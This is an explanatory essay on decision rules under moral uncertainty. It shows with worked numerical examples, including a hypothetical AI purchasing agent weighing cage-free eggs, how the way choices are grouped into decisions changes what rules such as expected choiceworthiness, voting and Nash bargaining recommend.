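# How the way an AI agent divides its choices into decisions changes what it does under moral uncertainty

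## Moral uncertainty, decision rules and decision boundaries

*Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty* (van de Poel, 2025) defines moral uncertainty as uncertainty about which moral theory is right. It differs from ignorance of the facts. A shopper may know exactly how a hen lived, what its eggs cost and who will eat them, and still not know whether buying the eggs is wrong. Philosophers have proposed several rules for choosing under moral uncertainty. Each rule compares options, so someone must first decide how much a single option covers. For some of the rules, that choice changes what the agent should do.

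Suppose an AI agent does the purchasing for a client who runs a chain of cafés. It orders eggs, milk, coffee and cleaning supplies all day, and it is unsure how much the welfare of farmed animals counts. It repeatedly has to choose between cheap eggs from caged hens and more expensive eggs from hens that go outdoors. The decision could be the click that puts one carton in the basket, the whole order, or a month of orders that draw on one budget. If the vendor runs thousands of copies of the agent for thousands of clients, the decision is arguably the policy all the copies follow, since copies with the same instructions and evidence will almost always decide alike. Which of these counts as the decision may change what the agent buys, even though the hens, the moral theories and the agent's confidence in each theory stay the same.

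### Theories, credences and choiceworthiness

Here, a moral theory is a view that ranks or scores options by how strongly morality supports them. An agent's credence in a theory is its degree of belief, from 0 to 1, that the theory is true. An option's choiceworthiness is the score a theory gives it. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) explain this score in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* as the strength of the decision maker's all-things-considered reasons for the action, according to that theory.

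Some moral theories only rank options from better to worse. Others also measure the distances between options, as the Celsius scale does for temperatures, where the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30 even though the zero is arbitrary. Comparing distances across theories is harder. Celsius can be converted into Fahrenheit because both scales measure temperature, but philosophers dispute whether an absolutist theory that sorts acts into permitted and forbidden measures the same thing as a utilitarian theory that only grades outcomes as better or worse. If it does not, one theory's scores cannot be converted into the other's.

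A decision rule turns the credences and the theories' verdicts into a choice. Philosophers call such a rule a metanormative theory.

Some philosophers think no such rule is needed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, name Elizabeth Harman, Brian Weatherson and Brian Hedden as defenders of the view that uncertainty about facts may affect what a person ought to do but uncertainty about morality does not. On that view, a buyer who is morally mistaken about hens acts wrongly however carefully she weighs her credences. The usual reply is that someone who packs a raincoat because of the forecast has not chosen badly if the day stays dry, and there seems to be a parallel sense in which someone can choose well or badly given her moral doubts about meat. This analogy is contested, though several published responses argue against the view. The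 boundary problem arises only for those who accept that moral uncertainty should guide choice, so this section considers what follows if it should.

### The main decision rules

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a grant-maker, Abdullah, who is undecided between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans. Three of the applications Abdullah has received are serious contenders. The scores below are Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's, but the credences of 0.6 and 0.4 and the calculations that follow are added here for illustration.

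| Application | All-species theory (credence 0.6) | Humans-only theory (credence 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Local eradication of a disease that mostly affects humans | 15 | 9 |

**Maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC).** Orthodox decision theory, on the account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, recommends maximising expected utility in the face of uncertainty. MEC carries this over to morality. It multiplies each theory's score for an option by the credence in that theory, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total:

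EC(a) = p₁·CW₁(a) + p₂·CW₂(a) + … + pₙ·CWₙ(a)

Here *a* is an option, pᵢ the credence in theory *i*, and CWᵢ(a) the choiceworthiness of *a* on that theory. Cash transfers come to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 10 = 10, leaflets to 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 0 = 12, and disease eradication to 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 9 = 12.6, so Abdullah funds the eradication. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) argue that MEC should be the standard treatment of moral uncertainty because expected utility is the standard treatment of factual uncertainty. In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord (2018) defend the rule for cases in which an agent can apply it. That qualification matters because the sum is meaningless unless the two columns share a scale.

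Where they do not, a defender of MEC can try normalisation, which puts the theories on a common scale, for example by rescaling each theory's scores so that all have the same range or variance. But a theory's range depends on which options are included. Abdullah has a fourth application, for migraine research that would inject rats with random chemicals, which scores −50 on the all-species theory and 0 on the other. Nobody would fund it, but including it widens the all-species range from 10 points to 70, so after normalisation the differences between the three serious applications count for much less on that theory than they would without it.

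**My favourite theory** needs no common scale because it ignores every theory except the one with the highest credence, *k*. The agent picks the option with the highest CWₖ(a), so Abdullah sends the money to the leaflets. He would do so even if the humans-only theory rated the leaflets a catastrophe. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt object that the rule ignores stakes. An agent with 51 per cent credence that an option is slightly better and 49 per cent that it is enormously worse still takes it. They also object that the rule depends on how the agent counts theories. If Abdullah divides the all-species theory into two variants that agree about every grant, with credence 0.3 each, the humans-only theory becomes the favourite at 0.4 and the money goes to cash transfers, though nothing he believes about the grants has changed.

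**Credence-weighted voting.** Here every theory votes, with a weight equal to its credence. In the simplest version the whole weight goes to the theory's top option, which makes the rule roughly equivalent to choosing whatever is most likely to be right. MacAskill and Ord discuss that idea under the name "My Favorite Option". It withstands the splitting trick, because the two variants would both vote for leaflets and their weights would add up to 0.6 again. A more refined version is the Borda count, which MacAskill has proposed for theories that only rank options. An option earns one point for each option ranked below it, and the rule maximises the credence-weighted total:

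V(a) = p₁·B₁(a) + p₂·B₂(a) + … + pₙ·Bₙ(a)

where Bᵢ(a) is the number of points from theory *i*. Over the three serious applications, cash transfers get 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, leaflets 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2, and disease eradication 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1. Leaflets win. The gap between 9 and 0 on the humans-only theory has shrunk to a single place in a ranking, and it is for this reason that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think voting a poor fit for theories that come with real distances.

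**The Nash bargaining rule.** Greaves and Cotton-Barratt borrow this one from John Nash's theory of how people divide the gains from an agreement. The theories stand in for the bargainers, and each has a fallback score dᵢ, the score it would get if there were no agreement. The rule picks the option that maximises the credence-weighted product of the gains over that fallback:

N(a) = (CW₁(a) − d₁)^p₁ × (CW₂(a) − d₂)^p₂ × … × (CWₙ(a) − dₙ)^pₙ

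The bargaining is only a metaphor, so there is no fact about what would happen if the talks broke down, and the fallback has to be chosen some other way. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider each theory's worst available score, a lottery in which each theory's favourite option wins with a probability equal to the credence in that theory, and a fixed outcome such as doing nothing. If Abdullah uses the worst scores in the table, 10 and 0, then cash transfers gain nothing on the all-species theory and leaflets gain nothing on the humans-only theory, so both products are zero. Disease eradication gains 5 and 9, and its product of 5^0.6 × 9^0.4, or about 6.3, is the highest of the three whole grants. Multiplying all of one theory's scores by a thousand doesn't change the ranking of the products, so the rule doesn't need a way to convert one theory's scores into another's.

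Under **proportional division**, an agent with x per cent credence in a theory uses x per cent of its resources as that theory recommends. Kaczmarek and colleagues start from the intuition behind this rule and illustrate it with Jane, who cannot decide whether it is morally better to fund deworming pills for distant children or local soup kitchens. Suppose she has 60 per cent credence in a theory on which a dollar for deworming does five times as much good as a dollar for soup, and 40 per cent in a theory with the ratio reversed. If she spends d per cent of her fortune on deworming, the expected choiceworthiness is 260 + 0.8d, which is highest when d is 100. MEC therefore sends everything to deworming, while proportional division sends 60 per cent. Kaczmarek and colleagues suspect that many people would also choose the 60 per cent split, and they note that large philanthropic funders already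 appear to do something similar.

The rule can waste money if applied without thought. Abdullah would put 60 per cent into leaflets and 40 per cent into cash transfers. If value rises in step with spending, that scores 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 10 = 16 on the all-species theory and 0.4 × 10 = 4 on the humans-only theory. Putting 75 per cent into disease eradication and 25 per cent into leaflets would score 0.75 × 15 + 0.25 × 20 = 16.25 and 0.75 × 9 = 6.75, which is better on both. The proportional split is therefore a dominated plan, meaning that some other available plan beats it on every theory the agent takes seriously. Kaczmarek and colleagues know of this weakness, and their own proposal uses the proportional split only as the fallback for bargaining between the theories. They also concede that the bare rule gives no recommendation when the options are discrete, as in the choice of whether to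 push a man in front of a trolley.

The same limit applies to the purchasing agent. It cannot buy one carton of eggs that is 60 per cent free-range, but over a month it can make six cartons in ten free-range. Proportional division therefore gives a recommendation only if the agent treats the month's egg purchases as one decision, rather than deciding on each carton separately.

### What the rules leave open

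All five rules take the options as given, and their formulas don't specify whether *a* stands for a carton, a basket or a year's purchasing. Decision theorists have long recognised a version of this problem, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use their terms for it. A "small-world" model covers one choice and its immediate alternatives, while a "grand-world" model covers more. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe an option in the largest such model as a complete plan for the rest of the agent's life, with an instruction for every contingency. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard that model as the most fundamental but completely impractical, so every real agent has to use a smaller one.

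The decision boundary determines which of an agent's actions it evaluates together as one decision. A rule is boundary-invariant if it recommends the same actions however the agent's choices are divided into decisions. A designer using such a rule could put the boundary wherever it required the least computation.

Economists and psychologists have studied the same line from the side of behaviour. Read and Loewenstein (1995), in *Diversification bias*, used the term "choice bracketing" for people's tendency to treat choices differently when they meet them together and when they meet them apart. The standard account came four years later. Read, Loewenstein and Rabin (1999), in *Choice Bracketing*, define broad bracketing as assessing the consequences of many choices taken together, and narrow bracketing as making each choice in isolation. (The recent paper *Bracketing Cluelessness* uses "bracketing"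 for something else, namely leaving certain considerations out of a decision.)

Read and colleagues reviewed evidence from many settings and concluded that broad bracketing generally serves people better, because it lets them take all the consequences of their actions into account. People often fail to do it even when they could. The benefit comes from interactions between choices. Read and Loewenstein give the example of choosing a wine to suit the main course. If the value of each choice did not depend on the other, the choices would be separable, and the diner could make them separately and lose nothing. Whether two choices are separable can vary from one moral theory to another.

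Interactions of this sort also occur in plainly moral choices. Suppose someone divides two lots of ten tokens between two strangers, Ana and Ben, and wants them to end up with equal amounts. In the first lot, each token pays Ana $2 or Ben $1. In the second, each pays Ana $1 or Ben $2. A narrow bracketer equalises within each lot, which gives each stranger about $6.67 per lot, or $13.33 in all. A broad bracketer equalises across both lots by giving Ana all of the first and Ben all of the second, so each gets $20. Both choosers hold the same view about fairness, and neither is uncertain about anything.

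Ellis and Freeman (2024), in *Revealing choice bracketing*, ran an experiment with this kind of structure. Their subjects made five decisions, each in one or two parts. In the two-part decisions, every good in the first part was a perfect substitute for a good in the second, so a broad bracketer only had to add. Some subjects chose among risky investments, some divided money between two anonymous people, and some shopped for goods to which the experimenters had assigned values. In each setting, 40 to 43 per cent of subjects behaved consistently with narrow bracketing, and at most 16 per cent with broad bracketing. After an adjustment for how precise each model's predictions are, narrow bracketing best described 74 per cent of subjects, and broad bracketing about 13 per cent. The sums were easy, so difficulty with arithmetic cannot explain much of the narrow bracketing. In an interview with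 Simon Fraser University (2024), Freeman said that full broad bracketing would mean considering all the choices one faces in life, which is very hard, whereas narrow bracketing only requires looking at the options at hand.

Read and colleagues also concede that a narrower bracket sometimes leads to better decisions. Self-control is the familiar example, since a writer with a daily quota of pages has to write today, but with a yearly quota he can always tell himself that he will catch up later.

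The general case for broad bracketing carries over only partly to moral uncertainty. It is strongest for an agent with one settled set of preferences and unlimited time to think, because a broad bracketer could always copy the narrow bracketer's choices and so can never do worse by those preferences. An agent uncertain between moral theories may have no single scale for comparing the results of broad and narrow bracketing. Comparison by dominance still applies, though. If narrow bracketing leaves the agent with a combination of purchases that is worse, on every theory it takes seriously, than another it could have chosen, then narrow bracketing has produced a bad result however the theories are compared.

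### The size of a boundary and its grouping

Decision boundaries can differ in which choices they group together, as well as in how many, though "narrow" and "broad" describe only the number. In another constructed example, the purchasing agent has four choices to make this week, because it orders both eggs and coffee on Monday and again on Thursday. It could bracket by day, treating each day's eggs and coffee as one decision, or by product, treating both egg orders as one decision and both coffee orders as another. Both schemes put two choices in each decision. But only bracketing by day allows the agent to give way on coffee in return for better eggs, and only bracketing by product allows it to buy free-range eggs on Monday and caged eggs on Thursday as a deliberate mixture.

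For a rule that looks for compromises between theories, which choices a bracket contains can matter as much as how many, because the rule can find a compromise only among the options inside the bracket. If one theory is mostly about eggs and another is mostly about how coffee growers are paid, a bracket containing only egg orders leaves no room for compromise, however many orders it contains. A much smaller bracket with one egg order and one coffee order would allow a compromise in which the egg order follows the first theory and the coffee order follows the second.

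Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, showed that subtle changes in presentation alter how people mentally group options, and that this grouping affects how they divide money among beneficiaries. The effect was weaker in people with relevant experience or stronger preferences. They studied groups of options on a single menu, whereas a decision boundary groups choices in a series, so the finding supports the point about boundaries only by analogy. Still, it is a reason to suspect that a ready-made grouping, such as one from a product catalogue or a ticketing system, will affect the result without anyone having chosen that grouping.

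### Wording, horizon and steps

Wording is one of three other features of an agent's work that are easy to confuse with its decision boundary. An order form might describe the same carton as "value eggs" or as "eggs from caged hens", and a buyer may respond differently to the two labels, but the action under evaluation is the purchase of one carton either way. Wording and bracket are distinct even though experimenters often use wording to induce a bracket. They might, for instance, show subjects the spread of total winnings from a hundred plays of a gamble instead of describing a single play and the number of repetitions.

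The planning horizon is how far ahead the agent looks when it works out consequences. An agent has a long horizon and a narrow boundary if it traces the effects of one egg order on farming ten years from now but judges that order separately from all its others. It has a short horizon and a wide boundary if it evaluates five hundred simultaneous orders as a single package but considers nothing beyond this afternoon's delivery.

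Software also breaks a task into steps, such as searching, comparing prices, filling the basket and paying. These steps of execution need not match the units the agent evaluates. An agent that compares whole baskets and chooses the best makes one decision, even if it then fills the basket through forty separate operations. If it instead chooses each of the forty items on its own, it makes forty decisions, though it may pay for them all with a single request.

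## When the boundary makes no difference, and when it starts to

MacAskill and Ord let MEC's options be acts, plans of action or anything else that someone can choose and assess. Under certain conditions, the purchasing agent will buy the same things whether it compares cartons or whole weeks of orders, because the best week of orders consists of the best carton chosen each time. This has a short proof, and the boundary can start to matter when any of the proof's assumptions fails.

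### Why separable choices can stay separate

Take an agent with two choices to make. It picks option x in one and option y in the other, and the pair (x, y) is its plan. Suppose that on every theory the value of the plan is the sum of the values of its parts:

CWᵢ(x, y) = uᵢ(x) + vᵢ(y)

Here uᵢ(x) is theory *i*'s score for x, and vᵢ(y) is its score for y. Weighting by credence and collecting the terms gives:

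EC(x, y) = [p₁·u₁(x) + … + pₙ·uₙ(x)] + [p₁·v₁(y) + … + pₙ·vₙ(y)]

The left bracket depends only on x and the right only on y. If every x is compatible with every y, swapping the best x into a plan that lacks it raises the left bracket and leaves the right unchanged. The same goes for y, so the plan with the highest expected choiceworthiness combines the best x with the best y (or any of the best, if options tie). Each bracket is also the expected choiceworthiness of one choice taken alone, so an agent that applied MEC to each choice separately would arrive at the same plan. More choices add more brackets, and the expected choiceworthiness of a group of choices is the sum of its brackets, so the argument holds for any grouping.

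My favourite theory passes the same test more easily, because the agent looks only at the favourite theory's score, uₖ(x) + vₖ(y). The best plan again combines the best x with the best y, even if the other theories' scores for one choice depend on the other. The favourite theory's score need not even be a strict sum, so long as its ranking of the options in one choice stays the same whatever the agent does in the other.

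### What the result depends on

Under MEC, the boundary is guaranteed to make no difference only if every theory with some credence treats the choices as separable, a proviso Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also attach to the claim. A single exception can change what the agent does. In a constructed example, an agent orders coffee on Monday and again on Thursday, each time from either of two cooperatives. It has credence 0.5 in a cost theory, which scores the more expensive cooperative 2 points lower on each order, and 0.5 in a fairness theory, which awards 6 points if each cooperative gets one order and 0 otherwise. An agent that treats each order as if it were the only one buys from the cheaper cooperative twice, because a single order can't be split and so can't earn the fairness points. Over the pair, however, giving each cooperative one order scores 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 2 = 2, against 0 for buying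 from the cheaper one twice. A wider boundary that included both orders would fix this, and so would a memory of where Monday's order went, since the agent would then send Thursday's to the other cooperative.

The option taken in one choice must also leave the options in the others open. A limited budget can break this condition. Suppose humane eggs would add 1 point of expected choiceworthiness on Monday and 5 on Thursday, and the budget covers only one humane order. An agent that decides day by day buys them on Monday and ends up 4 points worse off than if it had waited. This can happen even if the two orders are morally separate according to every theory, because both draw on the same money.

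Invariance also requires the agent to use the same common scale for comparing theories in every decision, whether or not that scale is the right one. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, describes a lottery winner choosing between a malaria charity and close relatives. An impartial theory, with credence 0.4, scores the charity 1,000 and the relatives 10. A family-centred theory, with credence 0.6, scores them 40 and 60. The charity wins by 424 to 40. But a theory of this kind fixes only the ratios between differences in its scores, so scores of 10 and 0.1 represent the impartial theory equally well. With those numbers the relatives win, by about 36 to 28. Makins considers this a serious problem for MEC, and it is, but it is separate from the boundary problem. An agent that used the first scale on Monday and the second on Thursday would favour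 the charity on Monday and the relatives on Thursday, with no change in its beliefs.

*Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (Gustafsson 2022) reaches much the same view. Gustafsson suspects that every exchange rate between theories is arbitrary, but points out that an agent following MEC never adopts a plan that is worse in expectation on every theory, provided its exchange rates stay fixed.

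The credences matter too, and here My favourite theory is the more fragile rule. Gustafsson imagines an agent with credence 0.5 in each of two theories who is about to learn of a new argument that will raise the credence in one of them to, say, 0.6. (The case works for any rise smaller than a quarter.) The agent will then choose between a safe option, which scores 4 on both theories, and a risky one, which scores 5 on the newly favoured theory and 1 on the other. My favourite theory picks the risky option whichever theory the argument favours. Before the agent learns of the argument, there is a 0.6 chance, if a given theory is true, that the argument will favour it. The expected score of this policy on that theory is therefore 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while always choosing the safe option scores 4. The same calculation applies to the other theory, so the agent follows a dominated plan.

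If the agent had treated the whole plan as one decision before the news arrived, it would have acted differently, because neither theory recommends the risky option in both cases. The agent could stick to a plan made at the start, but Gustafsson objects that this means ignoring moral evidence and giving one moment special authority over all later ones. MEC avoids the problem if the scores share a scale. The risky option then has an expected score of 3.4 after either piece of news, so MEC recommends the safe option each time, just as it would if applied to the whole plan. The problem doesn't depend on the news determining which choice the agent faces, since Gustafsson also constructs a longer case without that odd feature.

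### Four purchases

The fixed scale is the condition most likely to fail unnoticed, because an agent that normalises the theories' values may set a new scale for every decision. Ted Lockhart, for instance, proposed equalising the theories' ranges of value over the actions available in each situation.

In this constructed example, the purchasing agent orders milk and eggs on Monday and again on Thursday, choosing each time between the cheap and humane versions of each. Humane milk is expensive and does the cows little good, while humane eggs cost slightly more and help the hens a lot. The choices are separable, the agent can afford any combination, and its credences don't change.

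| Purchase | Gain from cheap on the cost theory (credence 0.6) | Gain from humane on the welfare theory (credence 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Monday's milk | 10 | 1 |
| 2. Thursday's milk | 10 | 1 |
| 3. Monday's eggs | 1 | 10 |
| 4. Thursday's eggs | 1 | 10 |

If the points in the two columns were already on one scale, an agent using MEC would buy cheap milk (0.6 × 10 = 6 against 0.4 × 1 = 0.4) and humane eggs (0.4 × 10 = 4 against 0.6 × 1 = 0.6). The invariance result implies that it would make the same choices wherever the boundaries between decisions were drawn. Suppose instead that the agent has no such scale and equalises the two theories' ranges within each decision.

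| Boundary | Ranges, cost theory and welfare theory | What the agent buys | Total gains, cost and welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each purchase alone | Milk 10 and 1; eggs 1 and 10 | Everything cheap | 22 and 0 |
| By product: {1, 2} and {3, 4} | Milk 20 and 2; eggs 2 and 20 | Everything cheap | 22 and 0 |
| By day: {1, 3} and {2, 4} | 11 and 11 on each day | Cheap milk, humane eggs | 20 and 20 |
| All four together | 22 and 22 | Cheap milk, humane eggs | 20 and 20 |

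When the agent judges Monday's eggs alone, it divides the cost theory's gain of 1 by a range of 1 and the welfare theory's gain of 10 by a range of 10. Both results are 1, so the theory with the higher credence prevails, and cheap eggs win by 0.6 to 0.4. Judging the two egg orders together doesn't change the choice. The cost theory's gain on one order is now 1 out of 2 and the welfare theory's is 10 out of 20, so cheap eggs win by 0.3 to 0.2. The choice changes when the agent judges all of Monday, eggs and milk together, because it can then compare the eggs with something else. The welfare theory's gain on eggs is 10 out of 11 and the cost theory's is 1 out of 11, so humane eggs win by about 0.36 to 0.05.

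Equalising ranges sets an exchange rate between welfare and cost. Inside a boundary that contains only eggs, one point of welfare is worth a tenth of a point of cost, and inside a boundary that contains a day's shopping, it is worth a whole point. The by-product and by-day schemes make decisions of the same size and differ only in which orders they group together. Merging less can even help. If the agent treats Monday's milk and eggs as one decision and judges each of Thursday's orders alone, it makes three decisions instead of two, and the gains are 21 and 10, which is much better for the hens than grouping the week by product.

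None of these plans dominates another. The cost theory ranks 22 above 20, so a defender of piecemeal buying can say that the result favours the theory with more credence. This defence is awkward because the catalogue's layout led the agent to follow that theory on eggs, where almost nothing was at stake according to the theory itself.

Changing the statistic doesn't help. Equalising the variance over the available combinations gives the same purchases at all four boundaries. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest measuring the spread only among options on the Pareto frontier, meaning those for which no alternative is at least as good on every theory and better on at least one. This stops dominated options, such as the migraine research in Abdullah's case, from affecting the spread. But where two theories disagree about a single purchase, both options are on the frontier, so the theories' ranges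 don't change.

### Normalising over all possible options

An agent could instead set the scale once, over a much larger set of options than the ones in front of it. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, call a method narrow if it equalises the theories within each decision situation and broad if it equalises them across all situations. They prefer the broad kind, in a form that equalises the expected range or variance over the sets of options the agent might face. (They argue for variance over range on other grounds.)

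They give two reasons. One is that narrow methods can produce cyclic choices. Suppose an agent has credence 0.4 in a theory that ranks C above B above A, 0.3 in one that ranks A above C above B, and 0.3 in one that ranks B above A above C. When there are only two options, every narrow method picks the one favored by more of the agent's credence. The agent therefore chooses B over A (0.7 to 0.3), C over B (0.7 to 0.3), and A over C (0.6 to 0.4), so a trader could keep charging it to swap one option for the next. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord count this against narrow methods but don't regard it as necessarily decisive.

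They give more weight to the other reason, that a narrow method can't let a decision matter more on one theory than on another. Whether to tell a lie may be a small matter for a utilitarian and a grave one for a Kantian, but giving both theories the same range erases that difference. The egg orders are an example of this.

The broad method solves the problem in the purchasing example. Suppose the agent expects to face each of the four purchases equally often. The cost theory's average range is (10 + 10 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 5.5, and the welfare theory's is also 5.5. If the agent groups the purchases by product or by day, both averages are 11, and if it treats the whole week as one decision, both are 22. Ranges of separable choices add up (as do variances, if every combination of options counts equally), so regrouping multiplies both averages by the same factor. The exchange rate between the theories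 therefore stays at one to one, and the agent buys cheap milk and humane eggs wherever it draws the boundary.

The answer now depends on the mix of choices that the agent counts as possible. If 10 per cent of its expected purchases are like milk and 90 per cent are like eggs, the average ranges are 1.9 for cost and 9.1 for welfare, so a point of welfare is worth about 0.21 points of cost. Humane eggs still win, with a score of 0.4 × 10 × 0.21, or about 0.84, against 0.6 for cheap eggs. If the share of milk falls to 4 per cent, a point of welfare is worth only about 0.14 points of cost, and humane eggs lose by 0.56 to 0.6. Two copies of the agent could therefore buy different eggs because of what else they expect to buy, with the copy that buys almost nothing but eggs choosing the cheap ones and the copy with a more mixed shopping list choosing the humane ones.

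MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord would not base the scale on the shopping list. They base it on all the options the agent might ever face, weighted by its fundamental prior, meaning the credences it would start from before any evidence. An agent that used its current credences would rescale its theories whenever it learned something, and could find itself obliged to take an option while knowing that it would later wish it had taken another. The fundamental prior never changes, so neither does the scale. But hardly anyone can say where a carton of eggs falls in the distribution of all possible options. They accept this because they are offering a criterion of what is correct to do and leave open which procedure an agent should follow, though somebody building a purchasing agent needs the procedure.

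Gustafsson doubts that the criterion works either. On some theories, the possible options have no best or worst. Total utilitarianism, for example, always ranks more happiness higher, so there is no range to equalise, and the variance may be undefined. Weighting the options by a prior can give a finite variance, but Gustafsson finds it implausible that what an agent should do today depends on priors it held in the past. He also agrees with a reviewer, Pivato, that the weighting is ad hoc. Normalising over all the plans open at the start of a task would avoid infinities and stop the agent from following the dominated plan in the new argument's case. But it would also make a later choice depend on options the agent can no longer reach, which Gustafsson thinks no conscientious agent should accept.

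These objections count against the claim that a broad method finds the correct exchange rate. They matter less if the method is only used to remove boundary effects, since any constant rate gives invariance, including one that a designer chooses. A designer who chooses the rate has made a moral judgement about how much hens matter relative to money, and can't present it as neutral statistics.

### Voting on one choice at a time

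Once the ranges are equal, a choice between two options depends only on how much credence favours each one, which makes it a credence-weighted vote. Such voting therefore has the same problem with boundaries, even when the theories only rank options and have no ranges to equalise.

Suppose an agent has to decide whether to pay extra for free-range eggs, fair-trade coffee and organic milk, and it finds three moral theories equally credible. One recommends paying extra for only the eggs and coffee, another for only the eggs and milk, and the third for only the coffee and milk. If the agent takes a vote among the theories on each product separately, paying extra wins two to one each time, so it pays extra for all three, which no theory recommends. If it takes a single vote on the whole basket, paying extra for all three gets no votes and the three recommended baskets tie.

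Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998), in *The paradox of multiple elections*, studied this pattern in real and imaginary elections. Their paradox occurs when the combination that wins office by office, or proposition by proposition, gets the fewest votes as a combination, or ties for the fewest. The three-theory case has the same structure as their smallest example, which has three voters and three offices. In a larger example with 13 voters, the winning combination carries each office by 7 votes to 6 and is the only one of the eight possible combinations that nobody voted for. They also found the paradox among some 1.8 million ballots from Los Angeles County in 1990, when no voter was on the winning side of all 28 propositions. This is not very surprising, since there are about 268 million possible combinations of yes and no votes on 28 propositions, and most were bound to get no votes.

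With four choices, the boundary can reverse the agent's answer to every question. Adapting another of Brams and colleagues' examples, suppose one theory has credence 3/11 and recommends no to all four questions. Four other theories have credence 2/11 each, and each recommends yes to three questions and no to a different fourth. If the agent votes question by question, yes wins every time by 6/11 to 5/11. If it votes on complete plans, no to all four wins with 3/11, since each of the other recommended plans has only 2/11.

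A plan that no theory recommends may still be a decent compromise. Brams and colleagues are careful not to claim that the voters would prefer some other combination. They score each combination against every vote, adding one point for each office on which the two match and subtracting one for each on which they differ, and prove that the office-by-office winner scores highest overall. In the three-theory case, yes-yes-yes scores 3 and yes-yes-no scores 1. This is a reasonable defence of voting choice by choice when each choice matters about equally to every theory.

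The defence fails when the stakes are uneven. *Only a Dictatorship is Efficient or Neutral* (Benoît and Kornhauser, 2009) describes three voters electing a sheriff, a judge and a fire chief. Each voter is on the winning side for two posts but cares most about the third, so all three would have preferred the losing candidates in all three posts. The voters' preferences are separable, so interaction between the posts doesn't cause this result. In the moral version, suppose each theory has 10 points at stake on the product where it recommends no, and 1 point on each of the others. Voting product by product selects yes-yes-yes, which gives every theory 2 points, while no-no-no would give every theory 10. Equalising ranges product by product selects the same dominated plan. MEC with a fixed scale can't select a dominated plan at any exchange rate, because a plan that scores higher on every theory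 also has the higher weighted sum.

This can happen only with three or more yes-or-no choices. With two, each winning answer has the support of theories that together hold more than half the credence, so at least one theory supports both answers. The resulting plan does everything that theory recommends, so no other plan can be better on it.

Benoît and Kornhauser also prove that, among methods that fill each seat using only the voters' rankings of the candidates for that seat, the only one that never elects an assembly every voter likes less than some alternative is a dictatorship, in which one voter's favourites always win. This holds with three or more seats, or with two seats and at least three candidates for one of them. If theories replace voters, the theorem means that a rule that settles each choice using only the theories' rankings within that choice must either always follow the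 same theory or risk choosing a dominated plan.

My favourite theory takes the first way out, at least as long as the credences don't change. MEC's way out is to use more than rankings, since a fixed scale makes the size of the stakes comparable across choices. The Nash bargaining rule also uses the size of the stakes, but its answer can change with the boundary even when every choice is separable.

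## Bargaining between moral theories over one choice or many

Under the Nash bargaining rule, the value of a further point to a theory depends on how much that theory has already gained. An agent using the rule picks the option with the highest credence-weighted product of gains over the fallback scores. It may also choose a lottery between options, and it never takes an option that leaves some theory below its fallback. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum and leaves the ranking unchanged:

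log N(a) = p₁·log(CW₁(a) − d₁) + … + pₙ·log(CWₙ(a) − dₙ)

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that the agent in effect maximises an expectation, as under MEC, but of the logarithm of each theory's gain. On a logarithmic scale, raising a theory's gain from 1 to 2 adds as much as raising it from 10 to 20, so the rule favours options that produce some gain under every theory. In one of their examples, three options score (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1) under two theories, with fallbacks of 0, and the agent takes the middle option whenever its credence in each theory is between 0.3 and 0.7.

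The proof that separable choices can be made separately also fails with the logarithm. A theory's score for two separable choices is u(x) + v(y), which MEC can split into two sums, but log(u(x) + v(y) − d) doesn't split. How much an extra point on eggs counts therefore depends on the same theory's score for milk, which an agent leaves out if it considers the eggs alone.

### Jenny's two choices

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show the effect with a character called Jenny, who faces two independent choices. She must either kill one person or let two die, and she must give about $1 million either to work on reducing the risk of human extinction or to local homeless people. She has credence 0.5 in each of two moral theories. On a total utilitarian theory, killing one is slightly better than letting two die, and the extinction-risk work is much better than helping the homeless. On a common-sense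 theory, killing is much worse than letting die, and helping the homeless is slightly better than the extinction-risk work. In each cell below, the utilitarian score comes first.

| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Fund extinction-risk work | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Support local homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

The choice about killing is worth 1 point on the utilitarian theory and 19 on the common-sense theory. The figures are reversed for the donation.

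Suppose Jenny takes up the killing first and ignores the money. More generally, let two theories disagree about a choice between two options, with s₁ points at stake on the first theory and s₂ on the second, and let p be the credence in the first. If the agent takes the first theory's option with probability λ, the expected gains over each theory's worst score are λs₁ and (1 − λ)s₂. Their weighted product is

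(λs₁)^p × ((1 − λ)s₂)^(1−p) = [s₁^p × s₂^(1−p)] × [λ^p × (1 − λ)^(1−p)]

The stakes appear only in the first bracket, which does not depend on λ. The second bracket is highest when λ = p. The agent should therefore toss a coin weighted by its credences, however high the stakes are for either theory. Jenny tosses a fair coin to decide whether to kill, and later tosses another to decide where the money goes.

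Each of the four combinations then has a probability of one quarter. The utilitarian theory's expected score is (10 + 9 − 9 − 10)/4 = 0, and the common-sense theory's is (−10 + 9 − 9 + 10)/4 = 0. One time in four, Jenny kills someone and gives the money to the homeless, which scores −9 on both theories.

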